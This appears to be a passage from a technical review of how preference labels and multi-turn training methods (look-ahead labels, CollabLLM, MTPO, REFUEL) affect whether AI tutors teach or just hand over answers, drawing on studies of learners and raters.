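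The pattern still suggests that the payoff depends on what the user does next as well as on the reply. Finished code can be valuable to a user who is likely to question it but worth little to one who is likely to paste it and move on. A rater who compares the code with a hint sees the same code in both cases. Developers also have options beyond giving only a hint or only an answer, such as having the assistant supply the code and then ask the user to explain a line of it.

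The value of a hint also depends on what follows it, and a trial in UK schools gives some idea of how much. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools, who used Eedi's online mathematics platform. Whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of the students saw a prewritten hint about the misconception behind their answer, and the other 74 got a live chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. LearnLM was instructed to guide the student with questions and not reveal the answer.

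When students retried the same question, the success rate was 65.4% after a prewritten hint with no follow-up, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 93.0% after a chat with LearnLM.

The first question of the next unit gave a better measure of learning, because it covered a new topic that built on the last one. Students got it right 56.2% of the time after a prewritten hint, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after LearnLM. The gap between LearnLM and the human tutors is 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4). The LearnLM Team estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM really did better. This is encouraging, but the data are compatible with no difference. LearnLM's advantage over prewritten hints is much more certain.

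The LearnLM result also involved human judgment, because a tutor read every message the model drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. The tutors left 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. The most common reason for their edits was pacing (44.3%), often because the model kept questioning a student who was losing patience. Without a tutor supervising LearnLM, some of those students might have given up. The trial had no group that was simply given the answers, so it can't show that guidance works better than giving answers.

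The study shows that a difference can appear late. By the end of the unit, 95.4% of students tutored by LearnLM and 94.9% of those tutored by people had correctly answered a question on the topic. If LearnLM did teach better, someone who saw only the chat and the rest of that unit would have found little sign of it in the students' answers.

### How soon the tests came

Most of these experiments measured delayed payoff over minutes. Liu and colleagues tested people as soon as the sidebar disappeared, about ten minutes after they had started using it. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the programming tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that a score that early may not predict longer-term skill. The Turkish study ran over a semester, but each exam came at the end of the 90-minute session in which students had practised. On Eedi, the next unit comes up as soon as a student finishes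 the current one, so the gap was probably minutes, or a week if the lesson ended in between.

The LearnLM trial lasted seven weeks, but the students who had live chats alternated between LearnLM and human tutors, so the trial couldn't measure the cumulative effect of either. To measure this, the LearnLM Team suggest keeping each student on one kind of support for several months and using outside assessments.

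Researchers have tested learners a week later, but they compared open access to AI with no access. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic in supervised sessions, and those who could use ordinary chatbots scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, an advantage that was still there a week later. Students had mostly used AI to explain or summarize the material, and only 16% had used it to draft their answers. Unrestricted help evidently doesn't always harm learning. The result fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who asked for explanations did better than those who handed the work to AI.

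It is hard to predict how months of use would change the gap between hints and answers. The gap could fade as everyone forgets the material, or widen if people who get immediate answers become less willing to struggle with a problem, as Liu and colleagues fear. But their evidence on giving up is mixed. In the second experiment, the AI group as a whole skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

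### Whether learners can tell what taught them

A rater choosing between a hint and an answer needs some sense of which will teach more. People who have just had a lesson should be better able to tell, but even they can be wrong.

The best-known demonstration comes from introductory university physics courses. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students to an active class or to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor. Both groups got the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues think students noticed the extra effort and took it as a sign that they were learning badly. The researchers warn that judging teaching by students' impressions could lead to promoting the inferior method, which is close to what premise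 4 predicts for AI assistants.

A survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* also found that students in classes with a lot of group activity were less likely to agree that they had learned a great deal (67.5%, compared with 77% in classes with little). But medical students in the randomized trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt that they had learned more in the active sessions. One possible explanation in that paper is that people with a degree and a year of medical school are better judges of their own learning.

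In Turkey, students were too optimistic about both chatbots. Those with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the books-only group but didn't believe they had, while those with GPT Tutor did no better than the books-only group but believed they had done significantly better. Students' beliefs still ranked the two chatbots correctly, and a comparison needs only the ranking. If the same students had been raters, they might have favored the hint-giving tutor.

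That may have been partly luck. Each student used only one of the chatbots, and students with GPT Tutor had also done far better during practice, which could easily have influenced their view of the exam. An assistant that always gave correct answers would probably have produced even higher practice scores, and students might then have thought it was the better teacher.

Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have judged their own learning more accurately. Those who had worked without AI correctly reported learning more. But all of them reported this after taking the quiz, so they had already found out how much they could recall.

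All this evidence is about learners, and a paid annotator is in a different position. If effort is what misleads students, it may not mislead an annotator, who reads the counting exercise in the dice example but doesn't have to list the rolls. But the annotator hasn't tried to use either reply, and so has no experience of learning from them. The physics result applies more directly to users who rate replies to their own questions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since they have to make the effort themselves.

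### What students say they want

Two surveys appear to disagree about whether students want reasoning support. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, asked 90 students and 50 educators about AI help in programming courses. Of the students, 68% preferred direct responses, while 62% of the educators preferred indirect help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 secondary school students in China what a mathematics tutor should do when they are stuck. Of these students, 65.6% chose hints and 3.0% wanted the correct answer.

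Much of the disagreement probably comes from the options students were given. Ma and colleagues offered a choice between direct and indirect help. Over half of their students had been programming for six months or less, and a beginner whose code won't run may want anything that gets it working. The Chinese students could choose between hints, more time to think, a question about what they didn't understand, and the answer. Their list had no worked example or step-by-step plan, so anyone who wanted substantial help short of the answer would probably have picked hints. The wording of that option, "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking," also makes it sound like the choice of a good student, and the invitations had come through teachers.

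The two groups look closer on more detailed questions. When Ma and colleagues asked students about the most help an assistant should be allowed to give, they most often chose a step-by-step plan, well short of runnable code. When the Chinese students were asked what a tutor should do if it could tell they were stuck, they most often wanted small hints first and stronger help if needed.

The timing of the questions can't explain the difference between the surveys, since both asked about general preferences and neither questioned students while they were working on a problem. Timing may help explain why people behave differently when using an assistant. Among Liu and colleagues' participants, 61% used the assistant mainly to get answers, and students with GPT Base also most commonly asked for the answer. These were different people from those surveyed, and the adults solving fractions online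 had little reason to learn. Still, a developer who relied on the Chinese survey alone would probably overestimate how often users ask for hints.

People can also prefer direct help when they correctly foresee its later effects. The programming students rated requests for generated code lowest of all question types for learning value, even though most of them preferred direct responses. They seem to have known that such help teaches little and wanted it anyway, perhaps to meet a deadline. A rater with the same priorities could correctly predict the delayed payoff of a hint and still choose the answer. When raters pick finished answers, their choices alone can't show whether they failed to foresee the later benefit or foresaw it and didn't much care.

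### From stated priorities to actual ratings

A developer could try to remedy this by telling raters in the instructions that learning matters more than convenience. Most raters would no doubt agree, but the instruction helps only if agreeing with it changes which replies they reward.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how much they valued qualities in an AI reply such as being factual or helpful. In each conversation they then held, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 of these ratings, comparing replies to the same message and controlling for which model wrote each reply.

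Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey didn't ask about it. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Replies with lists and headings also scored higher, while those with more of the language of refusals and AI disclaimers scored about 2.1 points lower per standard deviation. Chen and colleagues also devised text measures of the qualities in the survey, such as counting names and numbers to capture how informative a reply was. On average, people who said a quality mattered to them didn't give detectably more weight to the measure designed for it.

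Those measures were rough, and a different test gave a more favorable result. Chen and colleagues identified the models that other participants had perceived as strong on each quality. People who said they valued a quality rated those models higher, even though they never saw the other participants' opinions. Stated priorities therefore helped predict which qualities people rewarded, but were of little help in predicting which concrete features also affected their scores.

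A hint is usually shorter than a full solution, and a reply that holds back the answer may read a little like a refusal. If raters respond to length and apparent refusal in tutoring as they did in PRISM, even those who sincerely put learning first could score the solution higher. However, PRISM doesn't compare hints with answers, and its associations may not be causal.

More specific instructions might work better. Some PRISM participants asked for shorter or longer replies in their written comments, and those requests predicted how much weight they gave to length, even in later conversations. This suggests that "prefer the reply that asks to see the student's attempt" could have more effect than "prefer the reply that supports learning." But Chen and colleagues studied comments that people volunteered, and following someone else's rule may be different. A fixed rule would also favor asking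 for an attempt when the student has already made three.

### Whether expert raters would do better

Using teachers as raters would probably change the labels. If raters chose between a hint and an answer in the proportions that Ma and colleagues found for indirect and direct help, students would prefer the answer 68% of the time, and educators would prefer the hint 62% of the time. Training with the same settings as in the earlier examples squares the odds, so an assistant trained on the students' choices would give the answer about 82% of the time, and one trained on the educators' choices would give the hint about 73% of the time.

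The survey has no data on learning, so these figures don't show which assistant would leave its users better off. More than a third of the educators preferred direct help, and a third of the sample had taught for a year or less. To test expert foresight, researchers would have to collect teachers' choices between pairs of replies, randomly assign learners to receive one reply or the other, and check which learners did better later without help. The share of pairs in which teachers had picked the more effective reply would measure their foresight.

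The LearnLM trial comes fairly close to this. Its 17 supervising tutors were experienced, qualified teachers who judged each draft before they knew how the student would respond. In effect, each decision was a single-turn comparison between the model's message and what the tutor would have written instead. But the platform sent only the version the tutor preferred. Because we can't tell how students would have done with the rejected drafts, the trial can't show whether the tutors chose well. Occasionally sending a harmless draft unedited, at random, would have provided the missing comparison.

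Teachers also helped make GPT Tutor by writing its solutions and its advice on how to respond to common mistakes. Students who used it did better on the exam than those with GPT Base, but no better than those with only books, which is probably less than the teachers had hoped for.

The tutors' edits at least show that experts don't simply favor more questioning. All five tutors the LearnLM Team interviewed brought up the pacing problem, although they also admired the model's questions. One described LearnLM asking students who already had the right answer to explain how they got it, and imitated a typical response: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In such cases, even a tutor who would have ticked "indirect help" on a survey might well cut the questioning short.

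The tutors could make that judgment because they were in the conversation, and some had helped the same student before. Annotators who compare two replies may have the same training, but they usually don't know the person they are reading about.

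## Labelling a reply by simulating what follows

A teacher comparing two replies to a student she has never met has to guess how the student will respond. A developer can remove some of this guesswork by simulating the rest of the conversation from each reply and preferring the reply that led to the better result. The training data still consists of pairs of replies to the same history, so reward models and DPO work as before. This is the smallest fix to the single-turn comparison because it changes only the source of the label.

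### How to make a look-ahead label

Details vary between projects, but the general procedure is this:

1. Take a conversation history and have the assistant write two or more candidate replies.
2. Add each candidate to its own copy of the history.
3. In each copy, have a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) write the next message.
4. Let the assistant answer, and continue in this way until the conversation ends or reaches a set length.
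5. Score the result, for example by checking the final answer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times for each candidate and average the scores.
7. Label the candidate with the higher average as the preferred reply.

Developers simulate the user because a real person can't go through the same moment six times. However, *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that prompting a language model to act as a student works poorly.

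Without the averaging in step 6, most labels can favor the worse reply, even if the simulation runs all the way to the later problem. In the earlier worked example, the guiding question was worth 6 and the full solution 5, because the question gave the student a 0.6 chance of later success instead of 0.4. With one continuation from each reply, the question scores higher only if the student who received it succeeds and the student who received the solution fails, which happens just 36% of the time. Otherwise the solution scores higher, because its extra point for visible quality decides the comparison when both students succeed or both fail. Collecting more labels this way would not fix the problem.

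Averaging three continuations per reply raises the question's share to 54%, and averaging 25 raises it to about 76%. The difference between two single continuations is correct on average, as Gao and colleagues pointed out, but a label records only which reply won, not by how much.

### Clarifying questions

Zhang and colleagues applied look-ahead labels to factual questions that may be ambiguous. They call the labels double-turn preferences because the annotator sees one more exchange before choosing. Annotators answer the assistant's clarifying question, read its final answer, and then say which of the original replies served them best. For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators using public datasets in which several people had answered the same question. For each distinct answer, they simulated a user who wanted it.

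One question in their data is where in Greece the Olympic Games were held. A user thinking of the ancient games expects "Olympia," and a user thinking of the modern ones expects "Athens." If the assistant answers "Athens" directly, it satisfies one user and scores 0.5. If it first asks which games the user means and then answers both users correctly, the clarifying question scores 1. If it gets one of those answers wrong, the question also scores 0.5. Zhang and colleagues give the label to the direct answer when there is a tie, to discourage unnecessary questions.

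They trained three small language models and tested them on 1,960 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, of which people had marked 1,172 as ambiguous. The results below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers that it found.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
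| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn ones by about 5 points. Both sets of labels were rankings of clarifying questions against one another, so the gain shows that looking ahead picks out more useful questions, but not how strongly single-turn raters favor direct answers over questions, the subject of premise 4. The single-turn labels came from a general-purpose reward model without access to the expected answers, so some of the gain may come from having those answers rather than from the extra exchange.

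Zhang and colleagues trained another version to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly, this time comparing the two kinds of reply. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time. On their measure of whether it did so at the right times, it scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for answering just as often but at random, 60.1% for a prompting method and 57.7% for a separately trained classifier. They summarize this as a 3% improvement over existing methods.

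The classifier was better at recognizing the questions that people had marked as ambiguous (59.0% against 53.7%). But double-turn labels train a model to predict whether asking will help this particular assistant, which is a slightly different task. If the assistant is going to get the answer wrong even after the user explains, it might as well skip the clarifying question. The quality of the follow-up also matters. F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 when Zhang and colleagues had one Llama 2 model do both jobs, instead of using a separate model for the final answers as in the main experiment.

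Clarifying questions are the easy case for look-ahead labels because their benefit appears one exchange later and the researchers can check it against a known answer. The simulated user's task is also simple, since its prompt contains the desired answer and it only has to guide the assistant toward that answer without revealing it.

Simulating the dice student would be much harder. The simulator would have to imitate a student who doesn't know that the answer is 1/11, counts the rolls, perhaps makes a believable mistake, and learns something from correcting it.

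### Looking two exchanges ahead

*CollabLLM*, by Wu and colleagues, extends look-ahead to writing documents, programming and mathematics. The score of a reply m at history h, for a user with goal g, is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)],

where f is a simulated future of the conversation and E again stands for an average. MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward." The reward for a whole conversation has three parts:

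R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J.

S is a score for how the finished document, code or answer compares with a reference solution. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read and write. J is an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

Running every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues simulated at most w exchanges after each candidate reply, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They mostly used w = 2 and averaged over three continuations, which required up to twelve extra messages per candidate.

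On the document task, Wu and colleagues compared windows of one, two and three exchanges with rewards computed from the immediate reply. One of the immediate rewards had the same three parts as the full formula, so only the horizon differed. Looking ahead led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher engagement ratings. Longer windows generally helped, and they chose two exchanges as a compromise between benefit and computation.

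They also give an example of what the extra exchanges change. A user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. Another reply asks about the user's preferences first. An AI judge that rated only the immediate replies for helpfulness preferred the complete function, even though the code was wrong. With look-ahead, the question scored much higher because it led to correct code. This is a single example with an AI rater, but the rater made the mistake that premise 4 describes.

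The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also did better in new simulated conversations:

| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code (tests passed) | Mathematics (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. The absolute gains were 2 percentage points in code, 4 in mathematics and 1.8 points in BLEU, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a target article. Engagement ratings rose by 46.3%, which is less surprising because training had rewarded engagement.

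Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM with 201 people, recruited online to write a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower with CollabLLM than with the original model. One participant complained that the original model agreed with almost everything, while another praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of."

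This suggests, encouragingly, that people don't necessarily resent being asked to think. The set-up probably helped, though, because participants had made notes that the assistant couldn't see and were told to share them gradually, which left plenty for an assistant to ask about. Nobody had to write a second piece alone, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone became a better writer.

### What the reward counts

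Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0005 for mathematics. With their settings, the penalty for text reaches its cap at 2,000 tokens, where it cancels out the whole benefit of a correct answer.

Suppose this reward scored the two replies to the dice student. The full solution ends the conversation after 200 tokens, while the counting exercise takes 600 tokens before the student arrives at 1/11. Both conversations end with the right answer, so S is 1 for each. The token penalties are 0.1 and 0.3, which puts the full solution 0.2 ahead before the judge rates engagement.

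The judge's score could easily make up that difference, since its instructions favor assistants that ask relevant questions. But then the counting exercise would win because it looked engaging, whether or not the student learned anything from it. The exercise could also lose by far more than 0.2. If the student needs three more exchanges to reach the answer, a window of two ends too early, so S is 0 and the exercise falls another full point behind. The published grading prompt also bases the grade on whether the *assistant* gave the correct answer, so a tutor that lets the student say "1/11" may get no credit.

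A longer window would fix the early cut-off, but the reward would still not measure what the student can do alone. The length of the window and what the reward measures are separate choices. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of AI tutoring, notes that tutors tuned to give direct answers can score high on task success and low on teaching quality.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, kept the horizon short and changed the measure. They reason that people often can't answer a clarifying question because they haven't yet worked out what they want. Someone who asks for a poem about an animal may only realize they want a cat after reading a draft about a dog. The simulated user therefore has a hierarchy of wishes, from vague to specific, and can ask only for those it has already discovered. The assistant earns a point for each new wish its reply helps the user discover,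 and loses up to one point for excessive length.

In simulated writing and drawing tasks, assistants trained with this reward did better than CollabLLM, even though CollabLLM was trained with a longer lookahead. CollabLLM mainly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer. *DiscoverLLM* built that inability into its simulator, so the result partly follows from the simulator's design. But in a separate study with 75 people, *DiscoverLLM* also improved satisfaction and reduced the time taken.

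This reward comes closer than CollabLLM's to rewarding reasoning support, because it credits a change in the user's own understanding. But the change is in how well the user understands their own taste, and the assistant still writes the poem.

### The same measure at two depths

In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) instead kept the measure fixed and changed the horizon. They trained Llama 2 for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. It resembles reasoning support in that the counsellor tries to draw an answer out of the client. The simulated patients wanted to stop smoking or lose weight, and varied in how cooperative they were.

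At each point in a conversation, the assistant wrote several candidate replies. In one condition, an AI judge scored them immediately. In the other, the simulation continued for five more messages before the judge scored them. The researchers trained the assistant with DPO on the best and worst candidates, discarding pairs with nearly equal scores, and repeated the process for seven rounds. They tested each version on 96 patients.

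The original model averaged 3.45 on the judge's questionnaires. The best version without look-ahead reached 3.78 and the best with it reached 3.98, so more than half of the improvement came without look-ahead. The difference between the two best versions could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Look-ahead showed a significant advantage on only one of the two questionnaires behind the average, the one on the patient's relationship with the therapist.

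The results over all seven rounds are more favorable. The look-ahead version had the higher average in every round, and its best score came in the last one, whereas the version without look-ahead peaked in the fourth. This makes a real benefit more likely, but the rounds aren't independent tests, because each built on the previous one.

GPT-3.5 played the patients and also judged the conversations. More importantly, its questionnaires covered things like satisfaction, motivation and how close the patient felt to the therapist, but the score didn't include whether anyone smoked less. A therapist that is pleasant to talk to could therefore score well at either depth without changing anyone's habits.

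### Judging a tutor by the student's next reply

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) score a tutor's message partly by whether the student is likely to get the next step right. This is the tutoring work closest to a look-ahead label for reasoning support, and unlike CollabLLM's reward, it centers on the student's work.

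The researchers started from a public set of mathematics dialogues, in which crowd workers had tutored students played by GPT-3.5. For each turn, they collected candidate messages from the human tutor and three language models. They didn't simulate the student's reply in words. Instead, a model trained on such dialogues predicted the probability y that the reply would be correct. GPT-4o also graded each candidate on teaching quality, giving a score r that they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The grading criteria included accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and not giving away the final answer. The combined score was

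s = λy + (1 − λ)r,

with λ (here the weight on correctness, unrelated to the token charge above) set to 0.5. If two candidates differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the preferred reply in a DPO pair.

With the trained model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, as the tutor, the average predicted chance of a correct next reply was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained model nearly matched GPT-4o on teaching quality (9.37 against 9.40 out of 10). However, the researchers used the same prediction model and the same grader to create the labels and to evaluate the result. They had no real students, which they describe as the main limitation.

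Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained model raised the student's predicted chance of replying correctly mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. In one problem, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. The human tutor pointed this out and told the student to try again, GPT-4o explained half of the calculation and asked for the total profit, and the trained model asked for $50 divided by 2. The predicted chances of a correct reply were 0.33, 0.59 and 0.84, respectively.

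The grader gave both models' messages full marks for teaching. With λ at 0.5, the trained model's message scores 0.125 higher than GPT-4o's and becomes the preferred reply. Because the tutor chooses the question, it can raise the score by making the question easier. A student who can halve 50 hasn't shown that they understand profit, although breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, and many of the model's tasks were more demanding than this one.

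The measure can also give a good question a low score. Suppose the dice student counts 12 rolls and then finds the duplicate. The mistake may be the most useful part of the lesson, as it seems to have been for Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but a label based on the next reply would record only the wrong answer. Simulating one more exchange would at least capture the correction.

The ban on giving away the answer comes from the grading criteria, which a rater can apply to a reply without considering what follows. Much of what makes this tutor supportive may therefore come from a developer's decision about what good teaching is. When Scarlatos and colleagues gave more weight to predicted correctness, teaching quality generally fell.

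Their human evaluation also gives some evidence of how well raters can predict replies. Two university students ranked three candidate messages by how likely each was to produce a correct reply. On average they ranked the trained model's messages highest, but they hardly agreed with each other. The correlation between their rankings was 0.06, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Scarlatos and colleagues think this is partly because many of the candidates were close to equal. Two volunteers and 50 examples are too few to conclude much, but predicting even one reply ahead was evidently not easy for them.

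A newer method stops the tutor from gaining by choosing an easier question. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a chess tutor using a simulated player fitted to records of real games. Each training example starts with a bad move that someone actually played. The tutor comments on it, the simulated player chooses again in the same position, and a chess program measures how much better the new move is. The tutor's reward depends on this improvement, and the position is equally difficult whatever the tutor asks. The tutor could still earn this part of the reward by naming the best move, so a second part checks whether the explanation follows the intended teaching style. A third penalizes mistakes about the board.

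Competitive chess players then rated the tutors' explanations without knowing which tutor had written them. They judged 90.5% of the trained tutor's explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. They also rated the trained tutor highest for guidance and personalization. But the GPT-5.4 version was trained without the reward for teaching style or the penalty for mistakes about the board, so the trained tutor's advantage in accuracy over it may come from the penalty and not from better prediction of how players respond.

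The simulated player also gets its second try immediately, in the position the tutor has just discussed. An immediate retry can reveal little. In the LearnLM trial, for example, any difference between the model and the human tutors appeared mainly on the next topic. Yang and colleagues say their simulator covers only a single update after guidance, and they leave retention and forgetting to future work. A reward for lasting improvement would need to be based on a later test, in a new position and without the tutor.

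## Comparing whole conversations

A look-ahead label rates a single reply by what happens after it. A rater can also read two finished conversations that began with the same request and choose the better one. In the dice student's lesson, that rater sees the count of 12, the question about repeated rolls and the correction, without having to predict them. But one verdict covers perhaps ten replies, and the developer has to work out which of them made the conversation better or worse.

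### Preferences between finished conversations

Lang and colleagues have the assistant hold two conversations from the same starting point, such as the topic of a lesson. The rater's only feedback is a choice between the full transcripts. In one of their examples, a seller asks too high a price. A rater who saw only that message might rate it poorly, although it could be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

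Developers can train on these choices in two ways. Multi-turn RLHF still uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, which scores whole transcripts, and the assistant receives the score when the conversation ends. Lang and colleagues propose Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which replaces the scores with a model that takes two transcripts and returns the probability that the rater prefers one to the other.

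This matters when preferences form a cycle. Raters might usually prefer a patient lesson to a lively one, a lively lesson to a thorough one, and a thorough lesson to a patient one. No three scores can reproduce that pattern, because scores put everything in a single order, and no lesson is the best one to train toward. MTPO therefore trains toward a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and a teacher at equilibrium might vary its style in a similar way. MTPO also penalizes straying from the starting model, as ordinary RLHF does, and with this penalty there is exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy may still teach badly, because if raters favor entertaining lessons that teach little, it will give entertaining lessons.

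To decide which replies to encourage, MTPO needs a value for each one:

Q(s, y) = E[P(x ≻ π′) − αD | s, y].

Here x is the finished transcript if the assistant gives reply y at history s and then continues under its current policy. P(x ≻ π′) is the chance that this transcript beats one produced by a rival policy π′. D measures how far the assistant departs from the starting model from this turn on, and α sets the penalty for departing. The rival's conversation starts at the first message, not at s, so x is also compared with lessons that took a different path from the start.

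The rival is the assistant's own current policy, an arrangement called self-play. In each round of training, the policy changes according to

π_new(y | s) ∝ π₀(y | s)^(αη) × π(y | s)^(1−αη) × e^(ηQ(s, y)),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the current policy and η is the step size. The new policy is a blend of the other two, tilted toward replies that tend to lead to winning conversations.

Lang and colleagues prove that this process converges to the equilibrium. Their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to 1/(t + 1) after t rounds, so doubling the rounds roughly halves it. The bound also grows with the number of turns in a conversation. The proof assumes exact values and a separate probability for every reply at every history. Neither assumption can hold for language models, so the experiments use approximations.

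### A simulated classroom

The test was a simulated classroom called Education Dialogue. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote conversations of about 10 to 15 turns in which a teacher tries to teach a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student likes a particular way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and may become anxious, rude or disengaged when taught another way. The teacher also has a favorite method and doesn't know the student's. Lang and colleagues trained small T5 language models on these conversations to play the two roles, then trained the teacher further on Gemini Ultra's preferences.

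The researchers compared whole-conversation training with two single-turn baselines, both of which gave the AI rater a better chance than usual to account for a reply's later effects. In one, the rater saw two possible replies from the teacher and chose the one it expected to lead to a better interaction if the lesson continued. In the other, the researchers simulated the rest of the lesson from each reply and the rater compared the results, which amounts to a look-ahead label.

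Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 new conversations for each pair of methods. In this table, "single-turn RLHF" is the baseline whose rater had to imagine the rest of the lesson, and "MTPO" is a variant in which the assistant plays against a blend of its current and starting policies:

| Winner's share of comparisons | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF over starting model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
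| Multi-turn RLHF over starting model | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| MTPO over starting model | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The 95.1% may be a misprint, since the paper gives the losing side 6.9%, which would leave 93.1%.)

Judging whole conversations made a big difference with the larger model, even when the training method stayed the same. With the smaller model, multi-turn RLHF won only 54.8% of comparisons with single-turn RLHF. The standard error for 1,000 conversations is about 1.6 points, so this lead is probably not due to chance in the evaluation, but another training run might give a different figure.

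At the smaller size, switching from multi-turn RLHF to MTPO helped much more than switching from single replies to whole conversations. But aiming for an equilibrium doesn't help by itself. In a separate evaluation, single-turn RLHF beat an equilibrium method trained on the same single-turn judgments 62.8% of the time. Lang and colleagues think the single-turn preference model was inaccurate, and that optimizing for it moved the equilibrium method further from the starting model than RLHF.

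That separate evaluation also included the baseline of RLHF with simulated continuations. A smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, judged the conversations, and the results are averages over three training runs of each method. Multi-turn RLHF beat this baseline 59.2% of the time, and MTPO beat it 63.4% of the time. More surprisingly, the teacher whose rater had only imagined the rest of the lesson won 51.5% of comparisons with the teacher whose rater had seen it simulated, so seeing a simulated continuation apparently gave this AI rater no advantage.

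One possible reason is noise in the look-ahead labels, if the researchers simulated only one continuation per reply. Lang and colleagues suggest another reason, that estimates of what follows a reply go out of date as the teacher changes during training. They also point out that both baselines compare only replies to the same history, while MTPO compares lessons that may have differed from the start.

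The implications for learning are less clear, because the judge's instructions described a good interaction by elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic." The teacher should be clear and enthusiastic and encourage questions, and the student should feel comfortable asking for clarification and challenging ideas. Many of these qualities may help people learn, but a lesson could have all of them and leave the student as confused as before. Gemini Ultra, when writing the original conversations, also had to estimate the probability that the student had understood the material, but the comparison prompt doesn't use that estimate.

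The win rates therefore measure how well each method produced conversations that the AI judge preferred. No real students took part, and Lang and colleagues state that their goal in this environment was to match the judge's preferences rather than people's.

In a second simulation, a car dealer tries to get the highest price, so success could be measured objectively. An assistant trained by MTPO on comparisons of conversations reached an average reward of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 for one trained directly on sale prices. Multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. A single verdict on each pair of conversations can evidently provide enough information for training, at least when the verdict depends on the outcome that matters.

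### Crediting the reply where two conversations part

The two conversations in an MTPO comparison may differ from the first message. Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, makes the comparison more informative by giving both conversations the same beginning. The current assistant talks with a simulated user for up to five turns. The procedure then returns to a randomly chosen turn, generates a different reply there, and continues the conversation to the same length. A reward model scores both full conversations.

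If the two replies at the branching point are y and y′, and the conversations score R and R′, training minimizes

( (1/η)[ln(π(y|s)/π_t(y|s)) − ln(π(y′|s)/π_t(y′|s))] − [R − R′] )².

π_t is the policy that generated the conversations, and π is the policy in training. The first bracket measures how much training has raised the probability of y relative to y′. The second is the difference between the final scores. REFUEL changes the policy until these match as closely as possible, and changes only the replies at the branching point, so the later replies get no credit from this pair.

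In the earlier worked example, the guiding question lost most comparisons between single continuations, which made the labels misleading. Keeping the size of the score difference corrects this. The question scores 9 points higher in 36% of pairs, 1 point lower in 48% and 11 points lower in 16%, so it leads by 1 point on average. A least-squares fit estimates this average, so REFUEL can learn that the question is better from data in which it usually loses.

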